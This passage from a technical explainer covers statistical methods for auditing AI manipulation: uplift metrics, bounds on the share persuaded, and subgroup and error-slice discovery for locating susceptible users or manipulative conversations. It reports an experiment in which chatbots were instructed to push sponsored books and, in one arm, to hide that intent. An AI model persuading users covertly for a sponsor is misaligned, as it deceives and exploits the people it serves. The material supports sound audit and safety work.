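Z = Y(W − e) / [e(1 − e)]

With arms of equal size, Z is 2Y for people who met the AI and −2Y for people who did not. The average of Z among people with traits x is exactly the CATE, so the analyst only has to regress Z on the traits. But Z is noisy. Someone who finishes at 70 gets a Z of 140 or −140, though no effect on a 100-point scale can be that large. If scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, Z has a standard deviation of about 108, and the mean of Z over 80 people has a standard error of 12 points. Künzel and colleagues found that this method did poorly in their simulations, but said it might do better in other settings.

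The R-learner of Nie and Wager removes most of this noise by centring the data, as the causal forest does. It chooses the function τ that minimises

(1/n) Σ [(Y_i − m̂(X_i)) − (W_i − ê(X_i))τ(X_i)]² + a penalty on complicated τ

The predictions m̂ and ê for each person must come from models trained without that person's data. Otherwise m̂ can partly reproduce that person's observed outcome, and subtracting it removes some of the treatment effect as well.

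*Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) rewrites the same problem as a regression of (Y − m̂)/(W − ê) on the traits, with weights (W − ê)². When the two arms are the same size, every weight is 1/4 and the regression predicts 2(Y − m̂) for treated users and −2(Y − m̂) for controls, which is the transformed outcome after centring. *Treatment Heterogeneity for Survival Outcomes* (2022) also finds that the two methods nearly coincide when m̂ is close to zero, and that a good m̂ makes the estimates more stable. In the example above, subtracting even the plain average of 50 cuts the standard error for 80 people from 12 points to 4.5.

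Nie and Wager proved that, for one family of models, the R-learner has the same error bounds as it would if the true m and e were known. In a randomised audit the auditor does know e, so a poor m̂ adds noise without biasing the effects. The penalty is a bigger worry because it discourages any τ that assigns a different effect to a few people, so it can flatten a real effect on 2% of the sample, much as a forest does.

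Nie and Wager also show how to check a method when nobody knows the right answer. They took an experiment on get-out-the-vote phone calls with 1,895,468 people, in which the original researchers had found no effect on turnout, planted an artificial effect that depended on age and past voting, and checked whether each method recovered it. An auditor could do something similar by splitting the comparison arm at random, adding 30 points to the scores of a known 2% of users in one half, and running the whole search. In the same dataset, ignoring people's unequal chances of treatment gives a misleading apparent effect of 4 percentage points, whereas a proper analysis puts any effect below 1.

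Averaging the scores over a group is a poor way to report that group's effect, whichever method produces them, just as it is with a forest's predictions. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) show in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that such averages can be systematically wrong even in a randomised experiment with a correctly specified model, and that more data doesn't necessarily help. Their test compares a group's average prediction with the difference in average outcome between the arms in that group. They subtract only part of the discrepancy, because subtracting all of it tends to overcorrect small groups, where much of it is chance.

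### Judging a ranking without knowing anyone's true effect

An auditor can test the ranking on groups of people rather than checking individual scores. The auditor takes people whose data was held out when the score was built, sorts them by score, divides the list into bands and measures the effect in each band. If the ranking is good, the top bands should show the largest effects.

An invented holdout sample of 2,000 people has five bands of 400, with 200 people in each arm of every band. The outcome is whether a person chooses the option the AI promotes.

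| Band, highest scores first | Chose it with the AI | Chose it without | Uplift (points) | Uplift curve | Random order | Gap | TOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 (55%) | 60 (30%) | 25 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 90 (45%) | 70 (35%) | 10 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 80 (40%) | 70 (35%) | 5 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 150 (75%) | 140 (70%) | 5 | 9.0 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 50 (25%) | 60 (30%) | −5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

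For each row, the uplift curve gives the total extra choices per 100 people in the sample if only the bands down to that row were exposed to the AI. Band 1 contains 20 of every 100 people, and its 25% uplift produces 5 extra choices. Exposing everyone produces 8, so protecting band 1 alone would prevent 5 of them. If the auditor had ranked people at random, the total would have risen by 1.6 per band.

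Marketers plot this kind of running total as a Qini curve. The Qini coefficient is the area between this curve and the random line, which here is 0.2 × (3.4 + 3.8 + 3.2 + 2.6 + 0) = 2.6. A ranking no better than random would have a coefficient of about zero.

Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, place the Qini coefficient in a wider family. They start from the targeting operator characteristic, or TOC, which is the average effect among the top fraction u of the ranking minus the average effect on everyone. For the top two bands it is 17.5 − 8 = 9.5. A rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, is a weighted area under the TOC curve:

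RATE = ∫ α(u) TOC(u) du, for u from 0 to 1

Setting α(u) = u gives the Qini coefficient, and setting α(u) = 1 gives a measure called AUTOC. Both also work out as weighted averages of the uplifts in the bands. With five bands, the Qini weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4. The AUTOC weights are 1.61, 0.22, −0.30, −0.64 and −0.89, which put far more emphasis on the very top:

AUTOC = (1.61 × 25 + 0.22 × 10 − 0.30 × 5 − 0.64 × 5 + 0.89 × 5) / 5 = 8.4

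These measures apply to any ranking, including one not designed to estimate effects. A classifier trained only on people who met the AI would put band 4 first, because 75% of that band chose the promoted option, although 70% choose it without the AI. Ranking the bands by the percentage who chose the option after meeting the AI lowers the Qini coefficient from 2.6 to 1.6 and AUTOC from 8.4 to 2.4.

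In simulated experiments with 400 people, Yadlowsky and colleagues found that AUTOC detected a good ranking more readily when only about 10% of people responded to the treatment, while the Qini coefficient tended to do better when most people responded to varying degrees. AUTOC is therefore the better choice for a manipulation audit that is looking for a small group. If all 4,000 people in the invented audit were holdout data and a perfect ranking put the 80 susceptible people first, AUTOC would be about 3.5 standard errors above zero. The Qini coefficient would be only 1.5 standard errors above zero, and the auditor would probably miss the group. Comparing the top 2% with everyone would give a result about 6 standard errors above zero, but the auditor could rely on that figure only if they had chosen 2% beforehand.

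A RATE near zero can mean either that the AI affects everyone alike or that the ranking is bad. Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant evidence that effects varied between people in two blood-pressure trials, but strong evidence that they did in a large advertising trial.

### Four types of response

Uplift is a net figure. For a yes-or-no choice, each person belongs to one of four types, to which marketers have given names that *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) lists:

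| Type | Without the AI | With the AI | Marketing name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | Does not choose it | Chooses it | Persuadable |
| Moved the opposite way | Chooses it | Does not choose it | Do-not-disturb |
| Would choose it anyway | Chooses it | Chooses it | Sure thing |
| Never would | Does not choose it | Does not choose it | Lost cause |

*Uplift Regression* (2019) describes uplift modelling as an attempt to separate customers into these groups. Strictly, no data can do that, because we can observe each participant's choice with the manipulation or without it, but not both.

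The data do constrain the shares. Let p₁ be the proportion who choose the option with the AI and p₀ the proportion who choose it without. Everyone who chooses it with the AI was either moved or would have chosen it anyway, and everyone who chooses it without the AI either would have chosen it anyway or is the kind of person the AI moves the opposite way. Subtracting gives

share moved − share moved the opposite way = p₁ − p₀

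So the share moved is at least p₁ − p₀, or zero if that is negative. It is at most the smaller of p₁, the share who choose the option with the AI, and 1 − p₀, the share who don't choose it without the AI.

### Bounds in a commercial persuasion experiment

A recent experiment gives real figures for this calculation. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the US to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, believing that they would receive it. The software marked a random fifth of the books that each person saw as sponsored. There were five conditions:

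| Condition | What happened | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search-Placement | A search engine listed sponsored books first | 90 of 402 (22.4%) |
| Chat-Placement | A chatbot showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 108 of 403 (26.8%) |
| Chat-Persuasion | The chatbot also had instructions to talk people into sponsored books | 247 of 404 (61.1%) |
| Chat-Persuasion, Explicit | As above, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 222 of 400 (55.5%) |
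| Chat-Persuasion, Subtle | The chatbot also had instructions to hide its intent | 164 of 403 (40.7%) |

The chatbots ran on five leading models, with no significant differences between them. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the number of sponsored choices. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but fewer participants reported noticing any bias (14.6%, compared with 22.3% under ordinary persuasion).

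To isolate the effect of persuasion, the natural comparison is between Chat-Persuasion and Chat-Placement, which had the same interface and ran at the same time. The "non-persuading" chatbot still put sponsored books first, so the comparison leaves out whatever that ordering does. The difference is 61.1 − 26.8 = 34.3 points. The same totals are consistent with anything between these two extremes:

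| Type | If nobody moved the opposite way | If as many as possible did |
|---|---|---|
| Moved | 34.3% | 61.1% |
| Moved the opposite way | 0% | 26.8% |
| Would choose a sponsored book anyway | 26.8% | 0% |
| Never would | 38.9% | 12.1% |

Persuasion therefore moved at least 34.3% and at most 61.1% of participants towards a sponsored book. A larger experiment would reduce the sampling error in each bound, which is about 6 percentage points either way for the lower one, but it would not close the gap between them.

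It is hard to defend the assumption that nobody moved the opposite way here, though many analysts would make it and report 34.3%. Some people who notice a sales pitch turn against the product, and more than a fifth of those in Chat-Persuasion noticed something. When the researchers later revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 points in the persuasion conditions. That was a later decision, but it suggests that some people react against persuasion once they see it. The other extreme, in which more than a quarter of participants moved the opposite way, is also hard to believe, so the truth probably lies nearer the lower end.

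The types aren't fixed traits in this experiment either. The software chose which books to sponsor at random, so a reader set on one particular thriller would choose a sponsored book "anyway" only if that thriller happened to be sponsored.

Salvi and colleagues recorded participants' age, education, reading habits, AI use and attitudes to AI before the task, so these are pre-treatment traits. They leave who was more persuadable to future work. An uplift model could use their data, though a group making up 2% of participants would have only about eight people in each condition.

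### How traits narrow the bounds

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest possible bounds on the share of people whom a change makes worse off. (Whether being moved by an AI amounts to being harmed is a separate question.) He calculates the limits among people with the same traits and then averages them. Applied to the share moved, this gives

E[max(u(X), 0)] ≤ share moved ≤ E[min(μ₁(X), 1 − μ₀(X))]

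where μ₁(X) and μ₀(X) are the probabilities of choosing the option with and without the AI.

In a made-up audit with totals of 61% and 27%, the share moved lies between 34% and 61%. The participants are then split into halves by how often they use AI. Among frequent users the figures are 90% and 20%, so the AI moved between 70% and 80% of them. Among the rest they are 32% and 34%, so it moved between 0% and 32%. Averaging the halves gives a range of 35% to 56%. The more accurately the traits predict people's choices, the narrower the range.

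Kallus tested this on a French experiment with job counselling for unemployed people. Switching from private to public counselling appeared slightly beneficial on average. The lower bound on the share of people harmed was zero without using their traits, but rose above zero when traits were included, so the switch must have left some people without a job they would otherwise have found. The traits weren't very informative, so the range of possible values for the share harmed stayed wide.

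Even with the best bounds, an auditor can estimate how many people the AI moved but can't tell which ones. Kallus suggests starting with the groups whose estimated average effect is harmful, which in an audit are the people at the top of an uplift ranking. But this would miss people in groups where the AI's effects cancel out. If the AI pushes 40% of a group towards the promoted option and 40% away, the uplift is zero, and the model ranks the group alongside people whom the AI doesn't affect at all.

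## How estimated effects are turned into subgroups that can be described

A causal forest or an uplift model estimates an effect for each participant, but an auditor has to describe the susceptible people in words. A developer can add a safeguard for "people over 60 who trust AI highly", and another team can recruit such people and repeat the test, but neither can do much with 4,000 individual scores. The description is usually a rule made up of one or more conditions on pre-treatment traits, joined by "and". Some methods search the audit data for rules directly, while others first estimate an effect for each person and then look for rules that reproduce the estimates.

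### Model-based recursive partitioning

The method in *Model-Based Recursive Partitioning* (Zeileis, Hothorn and Hornik, 2008) starts with one simple model for everybody and splits the sample only where that model fits some people differently from others:

1. Fit a model of the outcome to all participants.
2. Test whether the model's parameters stay the same along each trait.
3. If they drift significantly, split the sample on the trait with the strongest drift.
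4. Repeat in each part until no test finds any drift.

For an audit with arms of equal size, the model can be as simple as

Y = α + β(W − ½) + error

where W is 1 for people who met the AI and 0 for the others, so that β is the AI's average effect. Seibold, Zeileis and Hothorn (2016) direct the search at the treatment effect, β. They used it to look for patients with ALS, a motor neurone disease, who respond differently to the drug riluzole. This focus is essential in an audit. People who agreed with the AI beforehand finish with higher scores in both arms, so α drifts along the first view even if the AI affects everyone equally. A tree that splits on α finds groups with different opinions, and they may be equally susceptible.

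The test for drift uses each person's pull on the estimate of β, known as a score:

s_i = (W_i − ½) × r_i

Here r_i is the residual, the person's outcome minus the model's fitted value. The scores add up to zero over the whole sample. Zeileis, Hothorn and Hornik put people in order of a trait, such as age, and check whether the parameters are stable along that order. Their test turns the running total of the scores into a single statistic. *Generalized M‐fluctuation tests for parameter instability* (Zeileis and Hornik, 2007) describes the family of tests it belongs to. If β is the same at every age, the running total stays near zero. If the AI moves older people more, younger people's scores are negative on average and older people's are positive, so the total falls and then rises back, and a deep enough dip is evidence that β changes with age.

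With a yes-or-no trait, the method only needs to add up the scores of the people who have it. In the invented audit of 4,000 people, the AI moves 80 recently widowed people by 30 points and everyone else by 2. The 40 widowed people who met the AI finish about 27.4 points above their fitted values, so the group's total is 40 × ½ × 27.4, or about 549. By chance alone, the total would have a standard deviation of ½ × 20 × √80, or about 89. The actual total is about six times that, so the method would split on widowhood immediately if the auditor's minimum group size allowed it. A causal forest with default settings can't make that split at the top of a tree. Even a group of about 30 such people would usually pass the test after a correction for trying 20 traits.

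If the method makes no split, the single starting model may be adequate. Kopf, Augustin and Strobl recommend that social scientists use the method to check this. But a small sample or a missing trait could also explain the lack of a split.

The method can also miss susceptibility that depends only on a combination of traits. Suppose the AI moves trusting older people and distrustful younger people by 10 points and moves nobody else, and that all four combinations of age and trust are equally common. The average effect is then 5 points at every age and every level of trust, so neither trait shows any drift. Huang and colleagues note that trees that choose one split at a time can miss such groups even with unlimited data.

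### Virtual twins and causal distillation trees

Foster and colleagues introduced the virtual twins method in 2011. A random forest predicts each person's outcome with and without the treatment, as if the person had a twin in the other arm. A decision tree then predicts the difference between these predictions from the person's traits, and each leaf with a large predicted difference gives a rule that describes a subgroup.

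In *A serious game for children with Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder*, the method selected 73 children for the planning-skills measure: all 26 girls, and 47 boys with a hyperactivity score below 17.5 and a conduct-disorder score of at least 1. The game's estimated effect was 2.17 points in this group and 0.65 overall. The researchers estimated the effect on the same children whose data they had used to find the subgroup, so 2.17 is probably too high. *Predicting Treatment Responses in Patients With Osteoarthritis*, which analyzed two drug trials, used model-based partitioning for the second step and corrected for this bias by bootstrapping, which means repeating an analysis on resampled versions of the data.

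Causal distillation trees, introduced by Huang and colleagues, generalise virtual twins. Any model that estimates individual effects can be the "teacher", and a small decision tree, the "student", is fitted to its predictions. The method fits both models on half of the data and measures the effect in each leaf on the other half.

The student's splits are more stable because it is fitted to smoothed predictions instead of noisy outcomes. It can also find a subgroup whose effect the teacher shrinks, as the forest did when it predicted 9.4 points for widowed people instead of 30. The student only has to separate widowed people from the rest, and their effect is then estimated on the held-out half. But the student can't find this subgroup if the teacher never separates it from the rest.

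In simulations with 500 people and 10 traits, causal trees and virtual twins often defined groups by irrelevant traits. Distilled trees usually found the right traits and cut-offs when the teacher model was also built from trees. When the teacher could only represent gradual change, the distilled trees put the cut-offs in the wrong places.

Cut-offs are unreliable if susceptibility rises gradually. Huang and colleagues show that, with n people, the error in a cut-off shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the effect jumps abruptly, but only to 1/∛n when it changes smoothly, even if the teacher is perfect. Halving the error in the smooth case takes eight times as many people, so an audit that reports "over 60" may have little evidence that the cut-off is 60 rather than 65.

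To choose a teacher, Huang and colleagues repeat the analysis on resampled data and check how similar the groups are each time. Their Jaccard subgroup similarity index compares two ways of dividing the same people into G groups:

SSI = (1/2G) × Σ_H N₁₁(H) / [N₁₁(H) + N₁₀(H) + N₀₁(H)]

The sum runs over every group H in either division. Among pairs whose first person is in H, N₁₁ is the number who are together in both divisions, and N₁₀ and N₀₁ are the numbers who are together in only one. Identical divisions score 1.

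Suppose one analysis of 100 people separates the 20 who are over 60, and another separates only the 10 who are over 65. The four groups score 0.15, 0.89, 0.47 and 0.79, so the index is 0.58. Only 10 people have changed groups, and an ordinary Jaccard index over all pairs would be 0.78. The new index is lower because it gives small groups as much weight as large ones. That suits an audit looking for a small group, but it also counts against teachers that find small groups, because the membership of small groups naturally varies more. A high score doesn't prove that the groups are right, because a teacher can make the same mistake every time.

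Huang and colleagues applied the method to 1,056 patients in an AIDS trial that compared zidovudine plus zalcitabine with zidovudine alone. The combination raised the share of patients who avoided serious decline by 13 percentage points (standard error 2.7). Of the 12 recorded traits, the tree split on CD8 immune cell count, body weight and previous treatment. Among patients with high CD8 counts and less previous treatment, the combination raised the share by 22 to 23 points. Patients with low CD8 counts and low weight didn't appear to benefit.

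Over 100 random divisions of the data, the distilled trees used CD8 count and weight more than 94% of the time, while a causal tree used no single trait more than 82% of the time. All three traits are medically plausible. But the 100 divisions reuse the same patients, so a chance pattern in this trial could recur in most of them. The evidence that the effects differ is also weaker than it looks from the stability figures. A leaf with 100 of the 528 held-out patients would have a standard error of about 9 points, as large as the gap between 22 and the average of 13.

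### Searching for the most affected group

A tree has to place everybody in a group, but an auditor may only want the group that the AI affects most. SIDES, which Lipkovich and colleagues published in 2011, searches for such groups without building a full tree. It starts with everyone, tries splits on each trait, keeps the more affected side of several good splits, and repeats the search within each of those. Options for scoring a split include the difference in effect between its two sides and the effect on the more affected side. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Subgroups with Maximum Treatment Effects without Causal Heuristics*, object that no theory shows which score to use.

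Some researchers argue that special scores are unnecessary for finding the most affected group. The group with the largest average effect must respond uniformly, because otherwise dropping its less affected members would raise the average. If the population divides into cells within which people's traits make no further difference to their outcomes, with or without treatment, the most affected group must be one of these cells. An ordinary decision tree that predicts outcomes from traits and treatment can recover the cells. The analyst then measures the effect in each cell on held-out data and picks the cell with the largest effect.

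Yang and colleagues tested this on 77 datasets with real traits and simulated outcomes, so they knew every person's true effect. The true effect averaged 10.5 in the group their method chose, compared with 7.8 for causal trees, 7.5 for distilled trees and 4.6 for SIDES. Their method ranked first on 52% of the datasets, even though the simulated outcomes didn't follow the assumption about cells.

An audit may be a harder case, because a tree that predicts outcomes splits on whichever traits predict them best. In the invented audit, a split on widowhood would remove only about 1% of the variation in final scores. If people's first views explained half of this variation, a single split on first view could remove about a third. The tree might then use all its splits on first views, though the auditor could reduce this problem by analysing changes in view instead of final scores. Picking the largest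 of several held-out estimates also introduces a new bias. If ten groups of 80 people all had the same true effect, the highest estimate would on average be about 7 points too high, so the auditor would need a third set of data to estimate the effect in the chosen group.

*Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments via Anomalous Pattern* (McFowland, Somanchi and Neill, 2018) proposes treatment effect subset scanning, which suits small groups better. The scan looks for a group whose treated members have outcomes that would be unusual among comparable untreated people. If the AI had no effect, about 5% of the people who met it would score above the 95th percentile of comparable untreated people. In the invented audit, about 18 of the 40 widowed people who met the AI would score above that threshold, compared with 2 expected by chance, an excess of about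 11 standard deviations. Over the whole AI arm, the count is about 138 against an expected 100, an excess of 3.9 standard deviations, so the scan would select the widowed group over the full sample.

The scan can also detect effects that cancel out. If the AI pushed half of a group up by 20 points and the other half down by 20, the average effect would be zero, but about 13% of the group would land in the top 5%. Methods that compare averages would miss this group.

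The drawback is a high risk of false alarms. By the same arithmetic, a single treated person who happens to land in the top 5% scores 4.4 standard deviations, which is higher than the score for the whole AI arm. The analyst therefore has to estimate how high the best score would be if the AI had no effect, for instance by shuffling the treatment labels and repeating the scan. McFowland and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, their method can control the rates of both false alarms and misses, and they give conditions under which it identifies exactly the affected group.

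### A natural goal that rewards uncertainty

Alam, Kundu and Linero (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning*, treat the choice of groups as a decision under uncertainty. A Bayesian model gives a range of plausible effects for each group, with probabilities, and the analyst picks the division with the highest expected utility. An obvious utility is how far the groups' effects lie from the overall effect τ:

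U = Σ_k (n_k / n) × (τ_k − τ)²

Alam and colleagues prove that maximising this favours groups whose effects are poorly known. The expected value of a squared gap is the square of the expected gap plus its variance, so uncertainty adds to the score. Their alternative imagines a follow-up study that checks the predicted effects, and subtracts λ times the expected squared error. For a single group, this makes the score roughly

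(estimated gap)² + (1 − λ) × variance

Suppose two groups are the same size. Group A has an estimated gap of 5 points with a standard deviation of 1, and group B has a gap of 3 with a standard deviation of 5:

| λ | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the obvious utility) | 26 | 34 |
| 1 | 25 | 9 |
| 2 | 24 | −16 |

With λ = 0 the analyst would choose B, although its effect may be no different from the average. Setting λ to 1 ignores the uncertainty and gives a version of virtual twins, while higher values penalise the uncertainty. Alam and colleagues suggest 1 as a default, with more caution if the groups will guide a costly study or treatment advice. A manipulation audit whose findings will lead to safeguards also calls for more caution. This needn't rule out a small group with an extreme effect. For the widowed people, for example, the squared gap is about 750 and the variance only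 about 20.

In data on 548 people from a trial of the diabetes drug canagliflozin, λ changed the ranking of groups the trial's designers specified in advance. The best division combined race with initial blood sugar when λ was 0 or 1, and sex with initial blood sugar when λ was 2. It changed because 384 of the 548 participants were white and the differences between races were less certain.

Alam and colleagues use all the data both to find the groups and to measure their effects, which normally exaggerates the effects. They argue that a suitable prior (the model's assumptions before it is fitted to the data) can largely prevent this by shrinking differences between people towards zero. In their simulations, 95% intervals covered the true effect about as often as they should when the amount of shrinkage was estimated from the data, but far too rarely when enormous differences were plausible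 under the prior. Splitting the data also gave reliable intervals, but much wider ones.

Whether this argument applies to an audit depends on the prior. Alam and colleagues justify shrinkage on the grounds that dramatic differences between subgroups are rare in medical trials, but an auditor is looking for such a difference in perhaps 2% of people. Shrinkage estimated mostly from the other 98% could make that difference look too small. Using held-out data avoids relying on the assumption that dramatic differences are rare.

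### When averaged predictions misstate a group's effect

Averaging the model's predicted CATEs over the people who match a rule is a poor way to measure the group's effect, even when the rule is good. Prediction errors tend to cancel over the whole sample but not within each group, because the model is trained to fit everyone at once. Persson and colleagues simulated an experiment with groups of 150 and 100 people and gave five common methods each person's group label. The group averages were still biased, and the direction and size of the bias varied by method.

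They estimate the bias in group g as

B_g = (average predicted effect in g) − (difference in mean outcome between the arms in g)

If B_g is large compared with its standard error σ_g, the predictions are off. The correction subtracts γB_g from every prediction in the group, where

γ = b_g² / (b_g² + σ_g²)

and b_g is the true bias, which the analyst has to estimate. Here is the calculation for the widowed people and for an invented group of 20, using the estimated bias in place of b_g and ignoring chance error in the average prediction:

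| | Widowed people (80) | Group of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted effect | 9.4 | 5.0 |
| Difference between the arms | 30.0 | 12.0 |
| Estimated bias | −20.6 | −7.0 |
| Standard error | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| γ | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Corrected effect | 29.1 | 7.7 |

For the widowed people, the evidence of bias is strong, and the correction removes nearly all of the bias. For the group of 20, the gap between 5 and 12 could easily be chance, so the correction closes less than half of it.

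Persson and colleagues tried this on an experiment at the travel website Booking.com with 18.5 million browsing sessions in each arm. The predicted effects varied much less between countries than the measured ones. Subtracting the full estimated bias made the most extreme negative error worse, while the partial correction matched fresh measurements most closely. The comparison needs fresh data because checking a correction against the data that produced it makes the remaining bias look too small.

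Averaging ratios across subgroups can also give the wrong ratio for the whole group, even when every prediction is perfect. Suppose the AI raises the share of people who choose an option from 10% to 30% in one half of a group and from 50% to 60% in the other. The ratios are 3 and 1.2, which average 2.1, but the share in the whole group rises from 30% to 45%, a ratio of 1.5. Weighting each half's ratio by the share of that half who choose the option without the AI gives the right answer. No such weighting works for odds ratios, which the DeepMind audit of Gemini 3 Pro uses, so auditors who want to combine results across subgroups should report differences in percentage points.

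### Choosing a method and the length of a rule

None of these methods has a universal minimum group size, because that depends on the effect, the noise and the settings.

| Method | Input | Output | Smallest group it can isolate | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based partitioning | Outcomes, treatment, traits | Tree with an effect in each leaf | About 30 people in the invented audit, if one trait defines them | Misses traits that matter only in combination |
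| Virtual twins | Predicted outcomes in both arms | Tree of predicted effects | Whatever the first model separates | Turns prediction errors into rules |
| Causal distillation trees | Predicted effects from any model | Tree with held-out effects | Whatever the teacher separates, with half the group left for measurement | Can be stable and wrong |
| SIDES | Outcomes, treatment, traits | Several promising groups | Set by the user | Results depend on the chosen score |
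| Subset scanning | Outcomes compared with those of similar untreated people | One most affected group | No fixed minimum; 80 people stand out clearly in the invented audit | Tiny groups score highly by chance |
| Decision-theoretic detection | Bayesian estimates of effects | Tree that balances differences against certainty | Smaller when λ is low | Relies on the prior |
| Maximum-effect tree | Outcomes, treatment, traits | One most affected group | Depends on how far the analyst prunes the tree | Splits on traits that predict opinions, not susceptibility |

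With any of them, the auditor must also decide how many conditions a rule may have. In the canagliflozin trial, going from four groups to eight increased the estimated variation between groups by 27% but also raised the average standard error from 0.122 to 0.146. Huang and colleagues found in simulations that trees with three or four levels chose traits much less consistently than trees with two, the true depth. They also tried RuleFit, which combines many overlapping rules, as the student. It sometimes estimated effects more accurately but included many more irrelevant traits.

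Suppose the invented audit had not asked about widowhood. A short rule, "lives alone", covers 400 people, including all 80 who are susceptible. The average effect across the 400 is 7.6 points, with a standard error of 2. A longer rule, "lives alone, is over 70 and moved house this year", might cover 60 people, 45 of them susceptible. The average effect across those 60 would be 23 points, with a standard error of about 5, but the rule would miss the other 35 susceptible people. With 20 yes-or-no traits, there are 9,120 possible rules with three conditions and only 40 with one, so a striking three-condition rule is much more likely to be a fluke.

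The better rule depends on what the developer will do with it. If the safeguard is a reminder that the chatbot may be trying to persuade, the short rule is better because it reaches everyone at risk and barely inconveniences the other 320 people. If the safeguard would block people from using the chatbot for financial decisions, the longer rule avoids blocking most people who don't need protection, but leaves almost half of the susceptible people unprotected.

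## Finding groups of conversations in which the AI manipulates more

The methods described so far are for finding people whom an AI influences more than it does others. An auditor can also search the transcripts for groups of conversations in which the AI manipulates more. This is a search for targeting rather than susceptibility, and it requires only the transcripts and a measure of how manipulative the AI is in each one. The tools come from error-slice discovery, a branch of machine learning concerned with finding slices, which are coherent subsets of text or images on which a model does worse than it does overall.

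Much of this work concerns images. A model meant to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays may instead learn to detect the chest drains that doctors use to treat them, and so miss collapsed lungs in patients who have no drain yet. If nobody recorded which X-rays show a drain, an analyst can't compare error rates with and without one. Audit transcripts pose the same problem, because the data has no column for whether a user sounded lonely or mentioned a recent death.

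### Domino's three steps

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a method that works as follows:

1. Embed. A pretrained model turns each item into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that items with similar meanings lie close together. Domino uses models that place images and written phrases in the same space.
2. Cluster. A mixture model sorts the items into clusters whose members lie close together and tend to go wrong in the same way.
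3. Describe. Domino averages the embeddings in each cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches what is left. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a cluster of bird photographs might just be "bird".

The mixture model assumes that every item belongs to one cluster. Each cluster j has its own centre and spread, its own mix of true labels y and its own mix of model predictions ŷ. The software chooses all of these to maximise

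Σ_i log Σ_j P(j) × P(z_i | j) × [P(y_i | j) × P(ŷ_i | j)]^γ

where z_i is the embedding of item i. When γ is zero, the clusters depend only on meaning. As γ rises, they depend more on the type of error.

An audit can drop y, since the right answer is always "no manipulation", and can replace ŷ with a judge's verdict on the transcript. Suppose a transcript's embedding fits two equally large clusters equally well, and the judge flags 50% of transcripts in one cluster and 5% in the other. If the judge flagged this transcript, the odds that it belongs to the first cluster are 10^γ to 1, or 10 to 1 when γ is 1 and 100 to 1 when γ is 2. If γ is too high, the method groups flagged transcripts that have little else in common.

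To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, a real or simulated model did badly on a group the researchers already knew about. Domino found that group in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first named the group correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on why the model did badly.

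So Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the problems the researchers knew were there. An auditor who runs it and finds nothing can't conclude that the AI treats everyone alike. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give a false sense of security.

### Manifold compactness and CB-SLICE

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, object that clustering pursues coherence only indirectly. Their method, MCSD, links every item to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space and treats a slice as coherent if its members have many links to one another. It gives each item a weight w_i between 0 and 1, chosen to maximise

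Σ_i w_i l_i + λ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j q_ij

where l_i is the model's error on item i, and q_ij is 1 if j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 if not. The weights can't add up to more than a fraction α of the dataset, and the items with the highest weights form the slice.

In an audit, l_i could be a judge's manipulation score from 0 to 1. With λ at 0.1, an isolated transcript that scores 0.9 adds 0.9 to the total, while a transcript that scores 0.5 adds 1.5 if it has ten links to others in the slice. The method therefore selects a closely linked group of fairly manipulative conversations over isolated, very manipulative ones. If λ is too high, it returns the most closely linked topic, whatever the AI did there. And because the auditor sets the size of the slice through α, the method returns a slice even if the manipulation is spread evenly.

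Yu and colleagues also tried MCSD on text, using a classifier that detects toxic online comments. The classifier detected 61% of toxic comments overall, 56% of those in the slice that Domino found and 25% of those in MCSD's slice. Most comments in MCSD's slice were positive about minority groups, so the classifier had apparently learned to associate such remarks with harmless comments.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works only with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE takes the items the model got wrong and finds the concepts that would change its answers most if altered. It clusters the items by the model's scores on those concepts, then describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which items belong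 to it. These descriptions come from the model itself, whereas Domino's come from a separate model that may have its own biases.

Both papers report precision at 10, the share of the ten most typical items in a discovered slice that belong to the known problem group. The CB-SLICE figures are for models that learned the concepts and the answers together.

| Test | Domino | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
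| Groups rare in the training data | 53% | 61% (MCSD) |
| Groups with many wrong labels | 52% | 61% (MCSD) |
| Groups affected by a misleading correlation | 36% | 47% (MCSD) |
| Birds on unusual backgrounds | 62% | 83% (CB-SLICE) |
| Faces with atypical hair or make-up | 64% | 84% (CB-SLICE) |
| Cats outdoors and dogs indoors | 86% | 91% (CB-SLICE) |
| Sums of two handwritten digits | 41% | 100% (CB-SLICE) |

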